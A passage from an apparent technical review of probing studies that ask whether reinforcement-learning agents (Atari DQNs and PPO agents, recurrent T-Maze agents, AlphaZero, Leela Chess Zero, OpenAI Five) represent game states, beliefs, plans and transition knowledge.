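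| Forecast | A later event, given how the agent and others go on to behave | In chess, White will lose the queen within ten moves | The rest of the game |
| Plan | A sequence of the agent's own future actions, or their effects | In Sokoban, the whole route by which the agent will push a box to a target | The rest of the episode |
| Transition knowledge | What each action would lead to, including actions the agent won't take | In Sokoban, pushing this box right would trap it in a corner | Trying each action in a copy of the game |

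Forecasts and transition knowledge are easy to confuse because both concern what happens next. In a Sokoban level with one box and a target on either side of it, one agent may have learned to push the box left and another to push it right. The correct forecast for the box's square is then "left" for the first agent and "right" for the second, although the board and rules are the same.

Now change the rules so that boxes can't move right. The transition function is different, but the left-pushing agent sees the same boards and makes the same moves as before. Its activations, the forecast labels and the probe's score are all unchanged, so even a perfect forecast can't distinguish the two sets of rules. The formula for the next state under a policy π explains why:

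P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The sum weights each action's consequences by the probability that the agent takes that action. If an agent always pushes left, the other actions have probability 0 and contribute nothing.

A probe that predicts an agent's next move is hardly evidence that the agent knows about its environment. The last hidden layer of any agent has to determine that move, so the probe should succeed there even if the agent acts purely from habit. The evidence is stronger when a probe predicts events many steps away, or events the agent doesn't control, such as an opponent's attack. An agent's plan can contain information about consequences, but perhaps only along the route the agent intends to take.

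A test for transition knowledge needs labels for the outcomes of actions the agent doesn't take. In the two-lever example, the network of an agent that always presses A could predict perfectly how often juice is about to arrive and still contain no information about the pellet from B. The test also needs to compare the probe with one trained on the raw board, because many one-step consequences are easy to decode from the board itself.

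## Present-state variables in Atari agents and agents with memory

Present-state variables are the simplest kind of information to test for. An agent that sees the whole screen has them in its input, but one that sees only part of its world has to remember or infer them.

### Maps of a Q-network's last layer

Early studies of deep Q-networks (DQNs) visualized activations instead of training probes on them, often with t-SNE, an algorithm that turns each list of activations into a point on a map and tries to keep similar lists close together. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and mapped the last hidden layer's 512 activations for 120,000 game states. They then coloured the points by features such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen, and looked for what the states in each cluster had in common.

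In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a layer of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces above the bricks. On the map, one group of clusters covered the digging and another covered play after the tunnel was open. Within each group, the clusters differed by the ball's position. Zahavy and colleagues call this a hierarchical grouping of game states, and conclude that the DQN is "learning an internal model" of the game without being trained to.

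The maps support a weaker conclusion, because two states can land close together when their screens look alike, when their values are similar, or when the same action is best in both, and the map doesn't show which. Random filters also produce similar activations for similar screens, so an untrained network could form clusters too. One Breakout cluster seems to reflect more than pixels, but a network that grouped states partly by value could produce it. A bug in the emulator sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and those states formed their own cluster, with values as high as those for a finished tunnel.

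The Seaquest map is more relevant to the fusion claims. The player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Surfacing without a diver costs a life. The map separated states with a diver on board from states without one, yet the network's value estimates were no higher with a diver. The last layer therefore encoded whether the submarine carried a diver, even though the state's overall value did not reflect it. This information probably still mattered for individual actions, since the agent had learned not to surface fully without a diver.

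Other early studies disagreed about how much these networks had learned. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) reports a unit that responds to submarines in a Seaquest agent trained with Ape-X, a variant of DQN. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) built a Q-network whose internal clusters they could turn back into images. The images for Ms. Pacman showed yellow blobs in many places, which they interpret as memorised positions of Pacman. They call the features "extremely shallow". Settling such a disagreement requires labels for the true state of the game.

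### The Atari memory benchmark

The Atari 2600 console stores the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used commented source code to work out what the important bytes mean in 22 games. They could then automatically label about 300 variables, including scores, clocks, remaining lives, and the positions of the player, enemies, and small objects such as balls and missiles.

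A byte has 256 possible values, so each probe is a linear classifier with 256 outputs. The researchers trained each one on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others, with no duplicates between the two sets. They scored the probes by F1, first averaging within each category of variable and then across categories. Only exact matches count as correct, so a probe that outputs 118 when the byte is 117 gets no more credit than one that outputs 20.

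The main experiments compare encoders trained without rewards or labels. Each encoder is a network that turns a frame into 256 activations. The paper's own method trains an encoder to recognise which frames follow each other, and it reached a mean F1 of 0.68 on frames from random play. An encoder trained directly on the labels reached 0.82, and always guessing the most common value scored 0.14. An untrained convolutional network scored 0.44, higher than an encoder trained to compress and reconstruct frames (0.40).

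In an appendix, Anand and colleagues probed model-free agents. They trained PPO agents for 50 million frames and probed the encoder whose output goes straight to the policy and value heads. The table shows the results for seven of the games, along with the mean score of the PPO agent that the researchers used to collect frames:

| Game | Agent's score | F1, most common value | F1, untrained network | F1, PPO agent |
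|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Seaquest | 1,620 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Venture | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Mean of all 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The PPO agents' features did worse than the untrained network's in 20 of the 22 games, tied in Asteroids, and did better only in Tennis. Training these agents to play generally made the variables harder for a linear probe to read. Anand and colleagues call the results "preliminary" and say they need thorough investigation with other policies and models.

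The agent scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, so it had little or no reward to learn from, and its poor features there are unsurprising. Its poor features in Pong are harder to explain, because it reached the maximum score of 21, and an agent can hardly win every point without using the positions of the ball and its paddle.

### The thin evidence on DQNs

The benchmark's agents were trained with PPO, and there is little direct evidence on DQNs. Later Atari studies have often used linear probes to predict something other than state variables. For example, *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used frames from a DQN's replay memory, but its probes predicted rewards and an expert's actions from the outputs of encoders pretrained with other methods.

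The closest recent study compares how DQN and PPO organise their hidden layers. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks of the same design, apart from the heads, to find the goal in a maze with six two-way choices. They recorded the activations for every state and measured how similar they were for two sorts of pairs:

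- Equivalent states, which have the same dynamics and rewards once states and actions are relabelled. In a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, for example, the other two corners are mirror images. These made up 2.4% of pairs.
- States with the same best action, which made up 30% of pairs.

In the DQN, equivalent states had similar activations, while states with the same best action mostly did not. The PPO network showed the reverse. To rule out data collection as the cause, the researchers trained a third agent that learns action values but, like PPO, learns from its current policy's experience. Its activations followed the DQN pattern. The difference between DQN and PPO also appeared in Pong, where the researchers used mirrored screens as a stand-in for equivalent states.

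This is a good reason not to assume that the PPO result holds for DQNs. A PPO network that groups Pong screens by which action to take would probably lose the exact positions of the ball and paddle. However, the maze result does not show that the DQN learned the maze's dynamics. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the equivalent states in this maze are also the ones that the value function groups together, so a network that grouped states purely by value would give the same result.

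Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, trained Q-networks on the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. In Seaquest, their best memory-only network without further tuning scored higher than a network trained on the screen (2,680 against 1,808), but in Breakout it scored lower (178 against 213). They describe the memory-only agents as unaware of Seaquest's oxygen and diver counters, although both were in the input. They did not probe the networks, so this is a judgement about the agents' play.

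A high probe score on ordinary frames would not show that an agent represents a variable robustly either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on more than 200 variations of Atari games, such as versions with new colours or simpler dynamics. People adapt to these changes easily, but the agents often failed.

### A comparison with explicit models

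Networks that predict the next frame have to keep track of objects, so they give a sense of scale. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two explicit models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong, using labels from the same memory benchmark. The probes were linear regressions, scored by R²:

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always predicting the average)

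An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average, and a negative score is worse. In Breakout, the best layers of IRIS and DIAMOND reached 0.85 and 0.81 for the ball's horizontal position, but only 0.58 and 0.57 for its vertical position. In Pong, both models scored 0.97 or 0.98 for the ball. Probes for the paddle's position in Breakout scored above 0.99, but so did a probe on the raw pixels, so that result is not evidence about the models. The raw-pixel probe scored −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position.

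These scores aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's F1, since R² gives partial credit for near misses, but they show that the height of a small ball can be hard to read even from a network trained to predict the screen. Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses the information the probes read, because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably do the same. The study's untrained baseline was also weak, scoring below zero even for the paddle, which a probe can read from raw pixels.

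### Beliefs about what the agent cannot see

Some facts are missing from the current screen. In the T-Maze, an agent walks along a corridor to a crossroads, where a treasure lies either up or down. Only the agent's first observation shows which. The agent gets a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall, and there are no other rewards.

A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Here a state consists of the agent's position and the treasure's location. With a corridor of length 50, there are 51 positions before the end of the episode and two locations for the treasure, so there are 102 states. After action a and new observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

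b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

O(o | s′) is the probability of seeing o in state s′, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The sum predicts where the action leads, and O then adjusts the prediction to fit what the agent sees.

Suppose that every step to the right fails with probability 0.2 and that all corridor squares look the same. After one attempt, an agent that knows it started on square 10 should assign probability 0.8 to square 11 and 0.2 to square 10. After two attempts, it should assign 0.64 to square 12, 0.32 to square 11 and 0.04 to square 10.

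The optimal action values depend on the past only through the belief, so an agent that computed the belief could discard the rest of its history. But updating the belief uses the transition function P, which a model-free agent doesn't have. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether recurrent networks that learn only action values come to track the belief anyway.

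They trained agents by Q-learning with five types of recurrent layer and, at intervals during training, estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the correct belief. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the T-Maze without random slips, an agent that plays well visits all 102 states equally often, so the mutual information can be at most log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. With a corridor of length 100, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

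The shared information rose with the agent's return, meaning its total discounted reward. The correlation was 0.82 in the shorter maze, where no network with less than 5 bits of shared information reached the maximum return. It was weaker, at 0.59, in a task where the agent climbs a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude.

These numbers show that the broad fusion claim, as worded, is false for these agents. Before the crossroads, the value of moving right depends only on the distance left to walk. With the study's discount factor of 0.98, it is about 1.46 at the start and 3.92 one square before the crossroads, wherever the treasure is. The other actions' values don't depend on the treasure's location either. If the hidden state held the agent's position and nothing about the treasure, it could share at most log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits, with the belief. The estimate of 6.5 bits therefore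 implies that it also held most of the one bit about the treasure, which the current values don't reflect. The treasure's location does affect a later value, so it is not independent of the reward.

This result reflects something the network had to learn, unlike a probe's score for an object on the screen, because a recurrent network can permanently lose its first observation and this one kept it for 50 steps. However, the mutual information doesn't show how easily a later layer could read the stored information.

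Lambrechts and colleagues also measured the information on sequences of random actions. It rose during training there too, although it was lower with more random actions. To track its position through moves it would not normally choose, a network has to account for those moves' effects. This hints at transition knowledge, but the evidence is limited because the hidden state updates only after the agent has acted and seen the result.

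Finally, they added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the hidden state gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. The hidden state still kept some information about the irrelevant variables. With four of them in the T-Maze, it held more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

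### Networks that only predict value

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) trained recurrent networks only to predict value, in simulations of experiments on mice, whereas the T-Maze agents also had to choose actions. In one task, an odour signals that a drop of liquid will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but on 10% of trials no drop arrives.

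The mouse can't observe directly whether a reward is still coming. Just after the odour, the correct belief that one is coming is 0.9. If the mouse is still waiting when half of the delivered rewards would have arrived, the belief has fallen to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. After 2.8 seconds it is 0.

The researchers modelled the task with 25 states, some for waiting for the next odour and others for waiting for a reward, and trained 12 networks of 50 units each. A linear readout of the networks' activations explained 67% of the variance in the correct beliefs after training and 41% before. In a version of the task where the reward always came, it explained 61% after training and 38% before. The networks learned from a single number per time step, although the belief consists of 25 numbers, one for each state.

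Two further results weaken the conclusion that learning to predict value requires beliefs. Networks with only two units predicted value well, but their activations resembled beliefs much less. Beliefs could also be read out linearly from some untrained networks with suitable random connections, because their activity reflected past inputs for long enough. Trained and untrained networks differed more clearly in how their activity changed over time. Activity should take longer to return to its resting state after an odour with no reward than after a reward, and it did in every trained network but not in the untrained ones.

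### What training on reward keeps

The studies of recurrent agents suggest that value learning keeps the variables that matter for reward and discards the others. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) is consistent with the first part of this pattern. Its simulated foragers could not sense how full they were. Recurrent agents estimated their fullness from memory, and fullness predicted their value estimates, whereas agents without memory could not estimate it.

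The rule is not reliable, though. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent PPO agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a large world, where they could see only a small area at a time. In some experiments, they also trained the agents to predict their position relative to their starting point. Agents without this training did worse in large arenas, which the researchers attribute to the network's inability to predict its own position. Position mattered for reward, but training on reward alone did not produce a good representation of it. Hennig and colleagues' results qualify the second half of the rule, since their larger networks held much more information about beliefs than they needed to predict value.

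In Pong, the rule implies that the PPO agent should keep the positions of the ball and paddles but may drop the two scores. The benchmark's appendix gives only one average per game for the PPO agents, so it doesn't show directly which variables became harder to read. But Pong has four categories of variable, and the position of the agent's paddle is the only variable in its category. If the average over the categories is 0.09, the F1 for that position can't be much above 0.36, even if every other variable scored zero. Dropping the scores therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the exact position of the agent's paddle, which surely matters for reward, was hard to read.

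One explanation is that the agent needs less precision than the benchmark's labels provide. To decide whether to move up or down, it needs to know roughly where the ball will be relative to the paddle. An early layer could compute this and pass on only the result, so a linear classifier could not recover the exact byte for either position from later layers. An agent in Pong also sees its paddle again in the next frame, so its last layer can drop the exact position without losing anything, whereas an agent in the T-Maze that drops its first observation has to guess which way to turn at the crossroads.

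One could test this explanation by probing the earlier layers of the same agents and by using labels such as "the ball is above the paddle". If probes could not decode the relative position from those layers either, that would be strong evidence against the rule. Tennis would still need a separate explanation, because the PPO agent lost on average, yet a probe decoded the game's variables from its features with an F1 of 0.66. The encoder trained on the labels scored slightly lower, 0.61, on frames from a PPO agent.

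## Chess and Hex concepts in AlphaZero's value-policy network

The Atari benchmark probed one layer of each agent, and its labels covered only what the console keeps in memory. Researchers can probe for a wider range of concepts in board games, because players have spent centuries naming the features of a good position and a computer can calculate many of them. Much of this research uses AlphaZero's network or closely related ones.

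### How far the network is model-free

AlphaZero's network learns its move probabilities by imitating a search, so how far it counts as model-free depends on what it learns from the search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a version of the program that ran 800 simulations before each move of its training games. Each simulation follows a line of hypothetical moves, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that did well in earlier simulations, and uses the exact rules of chess to work out the position after each move. The program then trains the network to match the share of simulations that each move received.

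If π(a) is that share for move a and p(a) is the network's probability for it, the loss for the policy output is

L = −Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

Suppose there are three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The search finds that the first move forces checkmate and spends 640 of its 800 simulations on it, with 100 on the second and 60 on the third. The moves' shares of the simulations are then 0.8, 0.125 and 0.075. The loss is about 1.46, and would fall to its minimum of about 0.63 if the network's probabilities equaled these shares. Training therefore makes the first move more likely because of positions the program only simulated. A Q-learning agent would have to play the move, and usually the rest of the winning line, before its value for the move rose.

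A player that simply makes the network's top move has no explicit model, so it chooses moves as a model-free agent does, but its policy output wasn't trained in a model-free way. The value output, which predicts the result of the game, was trained on the final results of games. This requires no model, although the search chose the moves in those games.

The network receives only a narrow summary of the search, a list of move shares that leaves out the positions the search visited and the reason a move won. If the network represents any of this missing information, it has reconstructed it. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, asks how a Go network of this type can approximate a search and whether it has to search internally to do so.

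A positive finding in AlphaZero's network can show that ordinary layers learn about the consequences of actions without a component built for that purpose. It is weaker evidence about agents trained on reward alone, because AlphaZero's network also learns by imitating a search. A negative finding would be stronger evidence about those agents, since reward alone is unlikely to teach something that imitating a search does not.

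### Chess concepts by layer and checkpoint

McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. The concept "has the bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts come from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, which adds up scores for features such as mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote 116 more themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

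The network has 20 blocks of layers, each ending in 16,384 activations. For every concept, every block and a series of checkpoints over a million training steps, the researchers fitted a separate regression on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts with continuous values, the weights w and the constant b minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σᵢ |wᵢ| + |b|)

Here zₙ is the list of activations for position n, cₙ is the concept's value there, and N is the number of positions. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the block. The researchers scored these probes by R² on new positions. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with each answer and scored the probe as 2 × accuracy − 1, so guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the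 time scores 0.8.

The result is a grid of scores for each concept, with network depth on one axis and training time on the other. The positions stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the network. For comparison, the researchers ran the same regression on the raw input and tried to predict random numbers from the activations.

Probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's layers than from the raw input. They could hardly predict Stockfish's total score, one of the most complex concepts, during the first 16,000 training steps, but from 64,000 steps onward they reached an R² above 0.75 after the tenth block. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

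Scores for concepts that depend on possible moves, such as threats, check and a chance to capture the opponent's queen, rose over the first few blocks. This is partly because each filter covers only 3 × 3 squares, so information about a bishop's long diagonal needs several layers to cross the board. The score for whether the opponent could deliver checkmate in one move kept rising through the whole network.

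Other concepts were easiest to read in an early block and became much harder to read later. These include threats, the difference in piece counts and Stockfish's measure of material imbalance. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses them in calculations and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last layer, as the Atari benchmark did with its PPO agents, would have missed them.

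Some results provide little evidence about learning. Probes could read the number of pieces of each type from both the raw input and every block. They never detected a few other concepts, many of them about pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop.

Another regression, in the other direction, predicted the value output from the concepts. Early in training, the value depended mainly on material. King safety and mobility became important only later. The value is a single number, consistent with the narrow fusion claim, but a probe can read many separate facts from the layers below it.

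### What looking one move ahead involves

All of these concepts are functions of the current board, but some take more work to compute than others. Counting pieces requires no knowledge of how they move, while detecting that the opponent threatens checkmate requires knowing where each piece could go and what position would result. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead.

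The label for a mate threat depends on the rules and not on what any agent goes on to play, so it is closer to transition knowledge than to a forecast. It is a very compressed form of that knowledge, because it covers all of the opponent's moves with a single yes or no. The network could also predict the label by recognising typical mating patterns, without working out any particular move.

The probes' mistakes are a second sign that the network looks ahead. The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score included 12 positions where the probe rated White's prospects higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation leaves exchanges of this kind to its search, so its score did not yet reflect the capture, but the network's activations apparently did.

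McGrath and colleagues caution that correlated variables can confound their probes and that no R² threshold determines whether a concept is present. Restricting a probe to few weights can also hide information. If the network marks a threat to the queen on the queen's own square, a restricted probe may use only the squares where such threats are most common and miss the others. A low score for "threats" is also ambiguous because Stockfish's number depends partly on how serious each threat is, and the network may weigh threats differently.

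They ran no interventions to test whether the network uses the concepts, and explain why that is difficult. Changing the board usually changes several concepts at once. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Editing the activations directly could produce unnatural ones.

### Hex concepts in the search and the network

Lovering and colleagues looked for concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. A *bridge*, for example, is a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect the pair. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other. They tested nine such patterns on an AlphaZero agent for a 9 × 9 board, at 21 checkpoints during training.

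Each pattern came in two versions. In the short-term version, chains of pieces connect the pattern to the player's two edges, so using it correctly wins the game at once. In the long-term version, the pattern is not connected to the edges and can only help later. Probes detected both versions far better than they did on scrambled boards, with slightly higher selectivity for the short-term version. In the trained network, long-term versions were easiest to detect in the middle layers and short-term versions in the final layers.

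Lovering and colleagues offer two untested explanations for why short-term patterns appear in later layers. Recognizing these patterns may take information from the whole board and therefore more layers, or the patterns may sit near the output because they directly determine the next move. The researchers see a similar division in the chess results, where check is easiest to read in later layers and material imbalance in earlier ones.

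Lovering and colleagues also compared the full program with the policy output alone. The program with search began to pass the behavioural tests earlier in training. Results on those tests also began to improve before the probe results did. They conclude that concepts emerge first in the search, and that the network then learns them as it is trained to match the search's choices.

This order is a reason to discount AlphaZero as evidence about model-free learning, because the concepts seem to enter through the search, which uses the rules. The conclusion is uncertain because the researchers did not test for a causal link and the tests suit a search particularly well. Each test is a forced position in which simulating a few moves reveals the losing replies.

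The agent learned the useful patterns better than it learned *dead cells*, which are empty cells that can't affect the result whoever fills them. Probes detected dead cells less reliably, and the trained agent still made moves with no possible effect in about 25% of the tests. Wasting a move in a game that is already won doesn't reduce the reward, so training does little to discourage it.

The patterns are arrangements of pieces on the current board, so the Hex probes are evidence about present-state variables. The patterns matter strategically because of later moves, but the probes did not have to predict those moves.

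### A later move decoded from Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tested directly for future moves in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that follows AlphaZero's design. The study used only Leela's policy output, with no search. The network had learned to imitate searches run by an earlier version of Leela, so the same caution applies.

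Leela's network is a *transformer* that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares and passes information between squares through components called *attention heads*. The score for a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Some knowledge of the rules is built in, since the input for each square lists the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move, and the program removes illegal moves from the output.

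The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line for both sides. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves.
- Leela gave at least 50% to each of them.
- The smaller network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the reply was predictable.

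The filter left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. It selects positions where simple pattern recognition is likely to fail but Leela succeeds, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. It also favours sacrifices, where the player deliberately gives up a piece. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, compared with 47% before filtering. Most of the effects were weaker in the other 17%.

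In one example, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. Counting each side's moves separately, the rook move is the third. The probe had to predict where the third move would land from activations computed before the first. It gave every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

Here h_y is the list of activations for square y, h₁ is the list for the square where the first move lands, and U and V are learned matrices. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

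The researchers then edited the network in three ways and measured the change in the log odds of the correct first move. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that Leela plays the move to the probability that it doesn't.

First, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered board. At layer 10, doing this to the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, which would cut a 50% probability to 13%. Doing it to the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

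Second, they examined an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. They set the one number that controls this connection to zero, leaving the network's other roughly 1.5 million such numbers unchanged. The log odds fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles.

The third edit gives the most direct evidence that the network considers the consequences of a future move. The researchers identified 78 of the network's 360 attention heads whose connections resemble knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network's choice therefore depended on what that piece could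 do from a square it had not yet reached.

The decoded third move fits the definition of a plan better than that of a present-state variable, because it is the agent's own predicted action two moves later and it affects the choice of the first move. The best line follows from the board and the rules, but finding it means working through several moves. Jenner and colleagues looked at one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares alternatives.

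### An earlier attempt to decode whole positions

A month earlier, *Visualizing neural network planning* (Wichers, 2024) had looked for planning in a chess network and found none. The idea was that a network considering a future position might store it in the same form as the current one. If so, a decoder that turns activations into boards should reveal those future positions when applied to the middle layers.

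Wichers first tried this on a network that counts the living cells after a few steps of the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to a fixed rule. The decoder saw only the starting grid during training, but its reconstructions of the later grids had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true ones. For chess, Wichers trained a decoder to recover the current board from the first layer of an AlphaZero network, and the board after the chosen move from the last layer of the trunk. In the middle layers, the decoder mostly produced the current board with apparently random pieces added or missing. It showed legal queen moves only some of the time.

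The two results are compatible because the methods detect different things. Wichers's decoder could find a future position only if the network stored something like a complete board in a familiar format. It would not detect a plan stored only as a mark on the square where the network's rook will land in two moves. Wichers also suggests that the network may plan in more abstract terms than the positions of every piece.

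Jenner and colleagues trained their probe on the correct answers, so it could learn any form that its formula can express. They also knew which squares to examine. But the probe could not have discovered a line they had not already labelled, whereas Wichers's method needed no labels for future positions.

### Longer lines and overruled solutions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the Leela experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes became less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move they were only modestly more accurate than probes of an untrained network. Edits to the fifth move's landing square also affected the first move, but the size of the effect depended on the arrangement of the moves. The attention head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the player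 had just moved, particularly in lines ending in checkmate.

Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. One would expect this if the network weighs the later consequences of each option, including the one it does not choose.

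Leela sometimes computes a winning line but plays a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the policy head to the network's intermediate layers to get a move from each one. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right first move but the final output did not. In these puzzles, a probe could predict the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Editing the network's look-ahead connections still lowered the probability of the correct move.

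The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and Leela usually played a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they edited the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The winning line can therefore be decoded even when other parts of the network lead Leela to play a different move.

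The failure didn't come from the search that Leela learned to imitate. When the researchers ran that search on the same puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. They suggest that Leela's preference for safe moves works well in the positions seen in training but carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies how a newer Leela network uses facts about the current board. It approximates the network's layers with a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. In one position, White's queen can capture a pawn on h7 with checkmate, because a black knight blocks the black rook that would otherwise defend the pawn. One feature marks the squares that the rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation onto h7, as though the rook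 defended the pawn, Leela's probability for the winning capture fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

The squares a rook defends can be computed from the current board, but the feature concerns a capture that Black could make only after White's move. It is therefore closer to knowledge of transitions than to a record of piece positions. The features that most influenced Leela's top two moves also overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to evaluate candidate moves partly separately.

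Simpler mechanisms matter in chess networks too. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes research on Maia-3, a small network in which one attention head suppresses aimless knight moves. Leela's look-ahead could also be a set of learned multi-move patterns, such as "a knight sacrifice here opens a file for the rook". Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish sophisticated pattern matching from true planning, and suggests testing such networks on versions of chess with slightly different rules. A network that works out consequences from how the pieces move might adapt with little retraining, whereas one that relies on stored sequences would have to relearn every sequence the new rules affect.

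## Forecasts of later events in OpenAI Five and other recurrent agents

Every puzzle used to decode Leela's third move came with a known best line, so the move could be labeled in advance. Most games have no known best line, so an experimenter has to label each moment by what happened later. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) did this with the Dota 2 agent.

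In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base, attacking towers and other buildings along the way. Each player controls a character called a hero. A game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of OpenAI Five's steps, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Five copies of one network control the five heroes. Each copy has a 4,096-unit LSTM layer with its own hidden state.

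Raiman and colleagues trained *hidden state decoders* alongside the agent to predict later events from this hidden state. The decoders are small multilayer networks, which are more powerful than linear probes. Their errors did not change the agent's weights, so training the decoders did not push the agent to make these events easier to predict. One exception was a predictor of which team would win, which sent a weak training signal into the agent.

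The main prediction targets were *team objectives*, in which the hero helps destroy an enemy building, and *enemy objectives*, in which the hero's team loses a building.

### The discounted-event label

The label for an event at step t is

y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900, or about 0.9989. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks slightly with each earlier step. At 7.5 steps per second, it takes these values:

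| Time before the event | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
| 2 minutes | 900 | 0.37 |
| 10 minutes | 4,500 | 0.007 |

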